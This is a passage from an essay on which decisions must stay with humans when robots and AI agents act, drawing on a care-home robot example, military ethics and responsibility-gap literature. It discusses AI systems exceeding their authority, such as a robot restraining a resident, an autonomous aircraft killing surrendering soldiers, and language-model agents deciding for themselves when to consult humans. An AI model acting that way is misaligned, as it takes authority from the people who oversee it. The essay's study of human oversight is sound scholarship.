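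A robot's motives hardly matter for most of what it does. A resident who wants her glasses gets them whether or not the robot cares about her eyesight, and few people ask why a bus driver stops at a red light. Purves and colleagues hoped that their argument would not count against driverless cars. If it applies only where a life is at stake, it has little bearing on ordinary household robots.

### Role reversal

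Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, began from the usual defence of human judgement, which is that people catch errors that machines miss. The two legal scholars expected this defence to wear thin as technology improved. They looked for one that would last and found it in democratic equality:

1. In a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be liable to have such decisions made about them.
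2. A juror could one day be the defendant. An AI system could not.
3. Therefore an AI system should not judge people, even if its verdicts are more accurate.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors come from the same public as the defendant and return to it after the trial. A juror can look at the defendant and think that, with worse luck, she might be on trial herself. They say the law will be ready for robot judges when robots can be put on trial too.

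Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, extend the argument to mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A program can hand down a shorter sentence, but they argue that mercy also requires a judge who could be in the defendant's position. A defendant facing ten years might care more about the length of the sentence than about who imposes it, and prefer a lenient machine to a harsh human.

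This argument holds even if a model gives excellent reasons, because the model still cannot go to prison. Role reversal is therefore the least vulnerable of the four arguments to technical progress, but it is more vulnerable to a question about its purpose. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal is valuable because it serves other ends, and that a court with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. If the purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, citizens chosen by lot could perhaps achieve it by setting limits on a machine's sentences. These citizens would be liable to the same sentences, although they would never have to look at the defendant.

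Human judges are not always likely to trade places with the people they judge either. A judge who grew up rich is unlikely ever to face eviction for unpaid rent. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only that the roles could be reversed in some meaningful sense, and the same law would apply to her if she lost her money, though that may not reassure a tenant facing eviction in her court.

### The Catholic version

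The Catholic Church has stated the view more broadly than any of these writers. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, holds that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and does not depend on any ability. If so, a machine does not gain standing by surpassing people in some ability. The note treats only humans as moral agents and says that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. It also says that decisions about a patient's treatment must stay with people, so the view applies to places like Mrs Harris's care home as well as to courtrooms and battlefields.

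Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), was about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He returned to the subject on 30 October in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Vatican, 2026), a speech to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. According to InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026), he called for human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, and described machines as instruments.

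A requirement for human oversight could be weaker than the note's rule that a machine must never choose to kill. Under some meanings of oversight, a person could supervise while the machine makes the choice, which the rule forbids. Someone who rejects the theology can still accept the Church's list of decisions, but would need other grounds for it, such as the arguments from dignity or role reversal.

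### From killing and punishment to care

Asaro thought that similar arguments might apply when machines decide to override other human rights, such as by detaining people, restricting their movement, evicting them or denying them healthcare. He did not develop the arguments for these cases, some of which arise in care homes.

The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a case from research by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues. A chief physician tells an experienced nurse to medicate an unwilling patient. The nurse refuses, respecting the patient's autonomy and knowing the patient can do without the medicine. The question is whether it would matter if the nurse were a robot.

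If Mrs Harris refused her pills and a robot held her jaw and made her swallow them, it would be overriding her control of her own body. Asaro and the Vatican want a human to decide on acts of that kind. Declining to force her would take nothing from her, so on this view the robot could put the pills down and tell the nurse without needing authorisation. The case is harder if the medicine is insulin, because leaving her alone could kill her. The robot should then call someone at once, and a person should decide whether to override her.

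The arguments apply well to physical restraint. Suppose that Mrs Harris wants to get up and the robot holds her in the chair because it estimates that she will probably fall. Even if its estimate is excellent, the robot would be treating her as something to keep upright, when she might think a walk to the window worth the risk. Role reversal also applies, more literally than it does to many judges, because a care worker, unlike the robot, will probably grow old and may one day sit in that chair. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson wrote about public decisions in a democracy, though, so applying their argument to a private care home extends it.

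Emergencies are a problem for this view. If Mrs Harris is confused and walking towards an open stairwell, and the care worker is on another floor, nobody can approve anything in time. Asaro wants a human to decide on every use of lethal force, but if restraint required the same, the robot would have to let her fall down the stairs. Defenders of the view could allow the robot to stand in her way while it calls for help, much as a stranger may grab someone about to step in front of a bus. A person would then decide whether to keep her in her room. This is sensible, but it gives the robot some authority to restrain people, and how much it should have depends partly on how well it recognises an emergency.

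Consent also limits these arguments. People about to be shot or sentenced have not agreed to let a machine decide, but Mrs Harris might prefer a robot to help her in the bath because being helped by a stranger embarrasses her. Anyone who insists on a human to protect her dignity would have to explain why her own view of it doesn't count.

Much of that morning's work falls outside all four arguments. It involves higher-level decisions, such as whether "tidy" includes the letters, whether to look for her glasses and when the room is tidy enough. The robot could get these badly wrong, and losing a letter from her sister would be upsetting. But only a very broad idea of dignity would require a human to decide about every piece of paper on the floor.

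### The decisions this view reserves

The table lists the decisions that a human must make if the view is extended in this way. The top two rows have the strongest support.

| Reserved decision | Main support | What a robot may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to kill someone | Asaro, Heyns, *Antiqua et Nova*; Purves and colleagues, with exceptions | Advise, or hold fire |
| Whether someone is guilty, what the punishment is, and whether to show mercy | Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, Asaro | Organise the evidence |
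| Whether to detain or restrain someone | Asaro, by extension; role reversal, by analogy | Warn, call for help, let go; perhaps block the way briefly in an emergency |
| Whether to override a refusal of medicine or care | *Antiqua et Nova*; the dignity argument, by extension | Offer, remind, report the refusal |
| Whether to deny or withdraw treatment | *Antiqua et Nova*; Asaro, by extension | Report symptoms, suggest options |

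The criterion behind the list is that a human must decide whenever the decision would take away a particular person's life, freedom, control of their own body or necessary care without that person's agreement. This holds however difficult the decision is and however accurately a robot could make it. A robot may not decide to keep Mrs Harris's door locked, even though that is mechanically trivial and the robot is allowed to do harder things, such as planning a route through a crowded dining room.

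The criterion is least clear when the robot has to choose whom to help first. If Mr Dunn is calling out because he is bored, the robot can finish tidying Mrs Harris's letters without a human deciding. If he has fallen and broken his hip, continuing to tidy would deprive him of care he needs, so a person should decide who gets help first. The care worker is on another floor, so the robot has to work out which of these is happening before anyone can apply the criterion.

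## The case for giving each decision to whoever makes it better

If a robot is better than the nurse at deciding when to lock Mrs Harris's door, people who hold the second view would let the robot decide. They care who decides mainly because it affects the outcome. The classic statement of this view is *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979), which is partly a reply to Weizenbaum. Moor asked whether there are decisions that computers could never make as well as people, and answered that nobody really knew.

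### Testing competence

Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought that people should test how good a computer is at a given kind of decision. They can look at its past decisions and the reasons it gives for them. Which matters more depends on how clear the standards are. A horse either wins or it doesn't, so someone who keeps picking winners doesn't need to explain how. It may be impossible to count how many of a professor's grades were correct, so anyone checking them has to look at the reasons.

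One of Moor's examples was MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on antibiotics. It applied more than 200 rules and could show how it reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, although they sometimes disagreed among themselves about the right treatment.

Weizenbaum argued that a computer would always be an outsider to human concerns. Moor replied that Weizenbaum was confusing a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat people better than anyone who shares their way of life, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at treating one.

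Moor's test is harder to apply to a robot run by a language model. The robot's record would be good evidence on tasks with a clear right answer, such as giving Mrs Harris the right pill, but its reasons should count for more on tasks without one, such as tidying her room well. However, a language model's stated reasons may not show why it made a choice, whereas MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had applied.

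Moor thought that "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless someone had rigorously tested the computer's competence. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only worked out which fifth of the staff had the least seniority.

### Three rules that Moor rejected

Moor considered three simple limits on computers and found exceptions to each. One was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. He agreed that a computer choosing which shoe someone puts on first would be a pointless intrusion. But he thought that if a computer made medical decisions far better than people, the lives saved could outweigh the pleasure and freedom of deciding.

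That pleasure still matters. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people would hand over to AI agents, participants considered the value of taking part in an activity as well as trust and money. Mrs Harris might want to sort her own letters even if the robot would do it better. Since little else depends on the letters, Moor's approach would probably leave the sorting to her.

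Another rule was that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Moor made exceptions for jobs so boring, slow or dangerous that sparing people from them is worth some loss of competence. For example, a care home could reasonably let a robot sort contaminated laundry even if it sorted slightly worse than a care worker. Moor's view compares all the consequences of letting a person or a machine decide, so "whoever makes it better" describes it only loosely.

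The last rule was that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. Moor imagined a case in which computers drove cars far more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode them. It would then be better to prevent overriding. The argument depends on evidence that overriding does harm, and it is strongest when the harm falls on others, as when a passenger grabs the wheel and endangers strangers. It is weaker for Mrs Harris, who endangers nobody by telling a robot to leave her letters alone.

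### The exception for goals and values

Moor kept one prohibition: computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which take priority. His examples included human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. People judge all their other decisions by these values and have no further standard for judging the values themselves, so no test of competence could show that a computer had chosen them well. Moor thought people would lose little by the prohibition, because they rarely change their basic values.

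Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that people cannot keep computers from choosing values, because of what values are and how they are intertwined with computer decision making. A planner that interprets goals is good evidence for her claim. Suppose Mrs Harris is asleep when her pills are due, and the robot wakes her whenever it estimates that a late dose has more than a 1% chance of harming her. The robot is treating that harm as 100 times as bad as a broken nap. If the threshold were 10%, it would be treating the harm as ten times as bad. Even though nobody asked the robot to weigh her health against her rest, it has to do so to decide whether to wake her.

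Moor could answer that health and rest are both human values, and that the robot has only applied them to one case. But his prohibition also covers priorities, and a robot that makes the same choice every afternoon for every resident has in effect set a priority. So Johnson seems to be right about planners. A weaker version of Moor's exception is still defensible: people keep the authority to set priorities and to correct a robot whose choices depart from them. In her contribution to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Johnson likewise argued that because people can't fully understand how AI algorithms work, they should adopt mechanisms to keep AI systems under human control.

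If a robot's decisions always involve values, people need to know how far its values can differ from theirs before they should stop delegating to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies this mathematically, starting with a machine that shares a person's values. In its example, the person must bet on which of two situations she is in, and she thinks they are equally likely. She wins 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong, so her own bet is worth 0 on average. The machine would give the true situation a probability of 80% in one case and 90% in the other, so it would bet correctly either way, and letting it choose is worth 1 to her.

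Delegating every possible decision to a machine is much harder to justify than delegating one kind of decision. People let a financial adviser invest their money despite fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser's skill is worth more to them than the fees. To delegate every decision, a person needs what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust, even if the machine shares her values. This means that, for any quantity, if she learns that the machine expects it to be at least some amount, she must expect at least that amount too. If the machine's values might differ from hers, the two must also be almost perfectly aligned.

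Herrmann and colleagues also consider a machine's reach, meaning the actions available to it, because a machine that can do more faces different decisions. A robot that can open drawers has to decide which ones to open, and a good record of clearing floors is weak evidence that it will choose well.

### Soldiers and robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin applied similar reasoning to killing, the decision Asaro most wanted a human to make. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure who is in front of it. It could have better sensors than a soldier, combine information faster, and feel no fear or anger. People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which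 may have contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin added that robots working alongside soldiers could report the soldiers' violations.

Arkin based the human side of the comparison on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a colleague who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

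These figures show that soldiers are far from perfect, but not how often a robot would mistake a farmer for a fighter. Arkin admitted it was too early to know whether his project would succeed, and listed distinguishing fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems. *Robots and respect*, which examines his case, discusses the limits of machine perception and the importance of context in applying the laws of war. Language models probably weaken the objection about context, because they can interpret situations that no programmer foresaw, but they can't identify someone the robot's sensors barely detect.

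Arkin (2013), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argued that if robots spared more civilians, there might be a "moral imperative" to use them. He compared this with Human Rights Watch's position on using precision-guided weapons in cities. But he expected robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, "not soon and not easily", and supported a moratorium in the meantime. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, added that states should ban the technology if it can't reduce civilian casualties. He also wanted robots to fight alongside soldiers so that people would not forget how horrible war is, a benefit that a count of casualties would not measure.

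Even a fair trial that favoured the robots might not settle the disagreement with Asaro, who would still limit them to advising soldiers.

### Counting the cost of errors

A machine can make fewer errors than a person and still do more harm. Suppose a care home has to decide which of them should manage its residents' medicines. In this invented example, a minor error, such as a late pill, does 1 unit of harm, and a severe one, such as a fatal overdose, does 1,000. The person makes minor errors in 2% of decisions and never makes severe ones. The machine makes minor errors in 1% of decisions and severe ones in 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Multiplying each error's probability by its harm and adding the results gives an expected harm per decision of 0.02 units for the person and 0.06 for the machine.

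| Who decides | Minor errors | Severe errors | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2% × 1 = 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Machine | 1% × 1 = 0.01 | 0.005% × 1,000 = 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Human in 5% of cases, machine in 95% | (5% × 2%) + (95% × 1%) = 0.0105 | 0 | 0.0105 |

The machine makes about half as many errors as the human, but the expected cost of its errors is three times as high. The last row assumes that the machine's severe errors all fall within a recognisable 5% of cases, perhaps those involving a few dangerous drugs. If humans decide those cases, the expected cost is about half what it would be if humans decided every case.

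This result assumes that someone or something can recognise the dangerous cases in advance, and whether a robot can do so is a separate question. If that check missed a fifth of the severe errors, the expected loss would rise to about 0.02, and the home would do no better than if humans made every decision. The calculation also assumes that minor errors are equally common in both groups of cases, that handing over a case has no drawbacks, and that people who now see only one case in twenty stay as good at the job.

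The human's lack of severe errors matters just as much. If the human made them as often as the machine, and in the same cases, the human's expected loss would be 0.07. Dividing the work would have an expected loss of 0.0605, slightly worse than the 0.06 from giving the machine everything. Arkin's case depends on a similar point, because he thinks soldiers often make the worst errors themselves.

Moor's method of checking the record could easily miss the problem. In a trial of 1,000 decisions, the machine would look twice as good as the human, with about 10 minor errors to the human's 20 and a 95% chance of no severe errors. The home would need a trial of about 60,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one severe error.

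### What "better" has to include

The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone can undo it. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, note that AI agents now delete databases and advise patients, and that people can't simply take back a wrong output. So a care home could sensibly let a robot arrange furniture if it makes mistakes 5% of the time, but not hand out medicine even if it makes mistakes only 0.1% of the time.

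Robots running the same model can also make the same error at the same time. A hundred care workers will mostly make different mistakes on different days, but a hundred robots might all misread a new pill packet on the same morning. Even if the number of errors over a year were the same, a hospital that could treat two overdoses a week might not cope with a hundred in one day. However, the robots' maker may be able to correct the fault in all of them overnight, while a care home would have to retrain its workers one by one.

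Keeping a good machine out of use also does harm, as Moor's cars and Arkin's "moral imperative" illustrate. Suppose staff in a group of homes miss ten serious falls a year and robots would miss only four. Each year of delay would leave six more people lying on the floor without help. These six are easy to overlook because nobody can tell which of the ten the robots would have found.

A home can reduce this harm by testing the robots before giving them any authority. Staff would keep making the decisions while each robot recorded what it would have done. Fifty robots making 40 recommendations a day would produce 60,000 in a month. The test would be imperfect, because nobody would see the results of a robot acting on its own choice, but it would be much safer than discovering fatal errors only after residents had died.

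### Tragic choices

Some decisions have no good answer, so no test can find one. Suppose Mrs Harris and Mr Dunn both fall equally badly at three in the morning, and the home has only one robot. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Whichever she saves, she may always feel that she failed the other. Danaher calls a choice tragic when moral obligations conflict in a way that no decision can resolve.

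Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can convince themselves that it wasn't tragic, leave it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Leaving it to another person often just moves the distress to that person. Facebook's moderators, for example, look at traumatic posts so that other people don't have to. Danaher thinks it is safe to assume that present-day machines don't suffer in this way, so letting them make the choice causes less distress.

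To gain this benefit, people have to accept a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Danaher thinks such gaps are sometimes welcome, because it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice. He limits the argument to such choices and to reliable machines, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

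Danaher also considers a coin toss, which might do just as well if the claims on both sides are equal, as they nearly are for the two residents. But dividing money between hospitals involves many unequal claims, and people may want a machine to weigh them. Another objection is that managers who delegate an allocation remain responsible for it. Danaher replies that two farmers can be right to take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator without being responsible for how the arbitrator divides it. He admits that companies could abuse the argument to escape blame, and he wants open discussion of whether a choice is really tragic before anyone delegates it.

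The regret that Danaher wants to spare people can be useful. A nurse who remembers leaving Mr Dunn on the floor for half an hour may insist that the home hire a second person for the night shift. The robot could record the delay, but the home's managers would find a record easier to ignore than an angry nurse. Danaher's argument is therefore stronger for conflicts that nobody could have prevented than for conflicts caused by a tight budget.

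Relatives who make medical decisions for a patient can carry a similar burden. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in planning for future medical care, notes that human proxies often reinterpret or override patients' wishes under stress or conflict. A machine might follow those wishes more faithfully, but a daughter who departs from a form her father signed five years ago may know that he has since changed his mind.

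### Who chooses the measure

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to decide what counts as better. In the medicine example, a severe error was 1,000 times as bad as a minor one. If it were only 100 times as bad, the machine's expected harm would be 0.015, and the machine alone would beat the human. At 200 times, the two would be equal. Testing can measure how often each kind of error happens, but not how many late pills are as bad as a death. Some people would say no number is. So whoever chooses how much worse a severe error is may also be choosing whether the human or the machine decides.

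A common reply is that people make such trade-offs too, but out of sight. Danaher discusses COMPAS, a program that some US states used to estimate whether defendants and prisoners would reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that it gave false high-risk scores to black people more often than to white people. The debate that followed showed that several reasonable standards of fairness conflict, so no system can meet them all at once. Judges face the same conflict but resolve it in their heads, where nobody can check it. Some defenders of algorithms see an advantage in requiring the people who design them to write the trade-off down.

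That reply is less convincing for a language-model planner, because its developers may never have written down how to weigh a late dose against an interrupted nap. Danaher thinks such opacity can be useful in tragic choices, since it spares people from confronting the trade-off. But it also makes it harder to tell whether the robot or the nurse decides better.

Testing can reveal some of the hidden trade-offs. People could run the planner through thousands of simulated afternoons, varying the risk from a late dose, to find the level of risk at which it starts to wake Mrs Harris. They couldn't do that with a nurse. But if the threshold turned out to be 1%, someone would still have to decide whether 1% was right, and Mrs Harris, her doctor and her daughter might each prefer a different number.

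## The case for delegating only what humans can control and answer for

Suppose nobody in the care home settles on a number, so the robot keeps using its own. One afternoon it lets Mrs Harris sleep through a dose that she turns out to need, and her daughter asks who is to blame. The developer didn't know Mrs Harris, the manager didn't know that the robot was weighing doses against sleep, and the care worker was on another floor. People who hold the third view think the home should have settled who would be responsible before it gave the robot this decision. They would delegate a decision only if people can control how the robot makes it and someone can answer for the result.

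### How everyone can escape blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary rule that people are responsible only for what they control. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible because he knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, an operator can learn from a manual what a machine will do, which gives him control over it and responsibility for using it.

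Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its programmer can't remove them all in advance. Matthias thought programmers were turning from coders, who write every line, into creators of "software organisms". He also thought society could not do without such machines, so it would have to deal with the gap in responsibility in its moral practice and its laws.

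Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a stricter conclusion from the imagined case of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, but Sparrow could find nobody to try in the pilot's place. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander accepted a risk by sending it, as he does when he fires artillery that may land off target. But the more the aircraft itself chooses its targets, as a shell cannot, the less fair it is to blame him. Trying the aircraft would be pointless, because punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that people take seriously.

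The whole argument runs like this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine control its particular choices.
3. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody could really punish it.
4. So it is not fair to hold anyone responsible for the harm those choices do.
5. It is wrong to fight a war by means that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths.
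6. Therefore it is wrong to use such machines as weapons.

Matthias argued that makers and users lack the control that responsibility requires. Sparrow added the steps about punishing machines and about war. He thought that accepting responsibility for killing an enemy is the least respect one can show him, and that the enemy's family is entitled to know who killed him and why. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders don't fully control, but are too young to answer for those choices.

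### Where the critics disagree

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument as incoherent. On its account, if a machine really makes decisions, it must be responsible for them, and if it doesn't, the people behind it made the decisions and are responsible. Sparrow's best reply is the example of child soldiers, who seem to fall between the two cases. But the comparison also weakens his argument, because most people readily blame a warlord who arms children. Sparrow could answer that people blame the warlord for recruiting the children, not for each shot the children fire.

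Some critics think indirect blame of that kind is enough. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because some harms are nobody's fault and indirect blame for the rest falls on designers, manufacturers or regulators. In effect, they hold that a person can be to blame for a harm without having controlled the machine's particular choice. On this view, Mrs Harris's daughter should ask who let a robot manage medicines when nobody had tested how much importance it gave to a late dose. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a lack of control over risk, because people should build autonomous machines so that the risk is morally acceptable.

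Others think armies can already fill the gap. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command can settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Johannes Himmelreich denies in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders lack control, and argues that they can be responsible because they are in command. These replies are fairly convincing for armies, where each post comes with duties. But a care home might buy its robot from one company, which licenses the language model from another and pays a third to install it, and nobody is in command of all three.

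The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* calls this the problem of many hands and lists it among several barriers to accountability, along with the ease of blaming the computer. It also reports two remedies from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. One is to assume that someone is accountable for a malfunction until a careful inquiry shows otherwise. The other is strict liability for some kinds of software, which makes the owner pay for harm even if nobody can prove fault. Under strict liability, Mrs Harris's daughter could get compensation without working out which company made the mistake.

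She might want more than money. People who suffer a serious wrong often want to see someone punished for it, and when a robot does the harm, there may be nobody who deserves the punishment. Danaher, who welcomes some responsibility gaps in tragic choices, calls this a "retribution gap". In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), he treats Sparrow's paper as the classic statement of the wider problem. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* names the objection after its central worry, that there is "no appropriate subject of punishment". People are likely to punish someone anyway. In the care home that would probably be the care worker, who was closest to the accident and had the least say in buying the robot.

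Someone else could protect her by accepting responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that people who hold a prestigious office should accept responsibility for what a machine does as a condition of holding it. Kiener (2022) also asks whether people can close a responsibility gap at will. That depends on what they accept. A manager can promise to explain the robot's mistakes, apologise for them and put them right. It is much less clear that accepting responsibility, even in a well-paid job, can make her deserve punishment for something she couldn't have prevented.

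Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is less worried about such gaps and challenges pessimists to say when they occur and why they would matter. Matthias's paper gives Königs some support. It describes a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. Sparrow accepted that such accidents happen in war too, but he objected to weapons that make them typical. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies to Königs that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one.

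This dispute is partly about what "responsibility gap" means. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be (2025)* argues that the concept is defective and should be split in two, with one part about knowledge and the other about misplaced control. The missed dose could involve both problems, since the daughter may be unable to find out who was responsible and the manager may have lacked control she should have had.

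The critics make a strong case that people are sometimes responsible for what a learning machine does. But blaming someone indirectly is fair only if that person had both the duty and a real opportunity to check the machine, so a care home has to give someone both before anything goes wrong.

### Handing over a decision without giving up responsibility

In *Computers in Control* (1999), reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik asked when it is rational to transfer authority to a computer and when doing so is an abdication. He distinguished several meanings of "responsible". A computer can be responsible in the way that a hurricane is responsible for felling an oak, or a heart for pumping blood. But moral accountability also involves giving reasons, admitting when they were bad, apologising and making amends. Kuflik left open whether a machine could ever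 do this, and argued that for now the people who design and use computers are accountable for them.

He also describes oversight responsibility, the job of reviewing how someone or something performs and backing it up, overriding it or suspending it when necessary. His main conclusion is that people may give computers a great many jobs but can never responsibly give up all oversight of them.

People can oversee a machine without watching its every move. Suppose a computer flies airliners more reliably than pilots do. Kuflik thinks a pilot might be wrong to take over merely to save 5% of the fuel, but should take over if the plane is heading straight for a mountain, because a computer that is more reliable overall can still make gross errors that a trained person would recognise. There may also be machines that nobody should override while they are working, such as Moor's imaginary cars, which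 crashed more often when people intervened. Even then, people must keep what Kuflik calls background oversight, by reviewing the machine's record from time to time and taking the job away from it if necessary. Kuflik suspects that Moor would agree, since Moor also wanted people to keep questioning a computer's competence and values.

Kuflik compares this to seeing a doctor. Patients defer to doctors without giving up their own judgement, and a patient whose doctor is drunk and rambling should leave, even if she knows no medicine. But recognising a gross error isn't always enough. A radiation therapy machine gave a 66-year-old man in Texas a fatal overdose after an operator corrected a mistyped command. A technician evidently told the patient, who was crying out in pain, that the machine could not have burned him. The staff trusted the machine more than the patient, and Kuflik thinks they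 should have been ready to shut it down.

A robot that drops a resident's pills in the bin is making a gross error, and a care worker who sees it can step in. A robot that lets residents sleep through slightly too many doses is harder to catch, because each choice looks reasonable on its own. Someone would have to go through a month of records to notice the pattern. For subtle errors like this, background oversight is more useful than a stop button, but only if the robot keeps records that a manager can understand and has time to read.

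### Tracking and tracing

People who debate autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", by which they mean more than a person pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with a theory of free will that holds people responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. They then treated the machine as part of the way a person decides, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

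The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. We can test for this by asking what the system would have done if things had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without fail. It was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing even when its answers were right.

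The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for what it does. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's problem, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this leaves a responsibility gap, even if everyone involved means well.

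Suppose the care-home robot throws away a letter from Mrs Harris's sister while tidying. To check its tracking, the home could ask what the robot would have done with a pizza menu in the same spot, or with the same letter on her bedside table. If it bins any paper on the floor and keeps any paper on a table, it is responding to where the paper is, not whether she wants it. It might have done well for months because most paper on floors is rubbish. If it normally keeps personal letters but misread this one because it was lying face down, its tracking is better, though not perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require perfection, but they think a robot in healthcare should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop. By that standard, a robot that ignored her "no" would be doing badly even if the paper had been a pizza menu.

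Tracing could fail in the same accident for a different reason. Perhaps the developer knows that the model misjudges paper lying face down but has never thought about care homes. The manager knows that families will blame her but believes the robot reads everything before discarding it. If the developer told her about the problem and she still let the robot handle paper, the tracing condition would be met. The letter might still be lost, but someone would have known the risk and had a chance to prevent the loss. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven value tracing mainly because it provides that chance, and less because it helps to find a culprit afterwards.

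The manager could also improve control by changing the room instead of the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the manager could provide a tray for letters, with a rule that the robot puts all paper in it and leaves the sorting to Mrs Harris.

Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has control of the weapon, and a manager who tells a robot to throw away residents' complaints has control of the robot.

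### When the machine decides whether to ask

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks language models can leave humans in control in name only. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) is mainly about the steps before a strike, when armies combine drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture. An agent run by a language model could be very useful here. A commander might say that one of several trucks seems to be carrying a hostage, and the agent could notice that three cameras had caught a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. Older systems needed programmers to anticipate such goals.

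Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. But the US Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for using agents in work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike. A few days later, the Pentagon's innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people command groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

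She identifies four features that make these agents attractive: initiative, interpretation, the ability to set sub-goals, and a memory that changes as they work. Each moves some authority from people to the machine, over what to believe as well as what to do. Initiative has the most effect on when a human gets to decide. A conventional system stops for human input at points its designers fixed. An agent can instead send another drone to look again, or accept a lower level of confidence because its memory records that shade made a similar vehicle look a different colour last time. Even if programmers write a rule about when the agent must consult a human, the language model interprets that rule.

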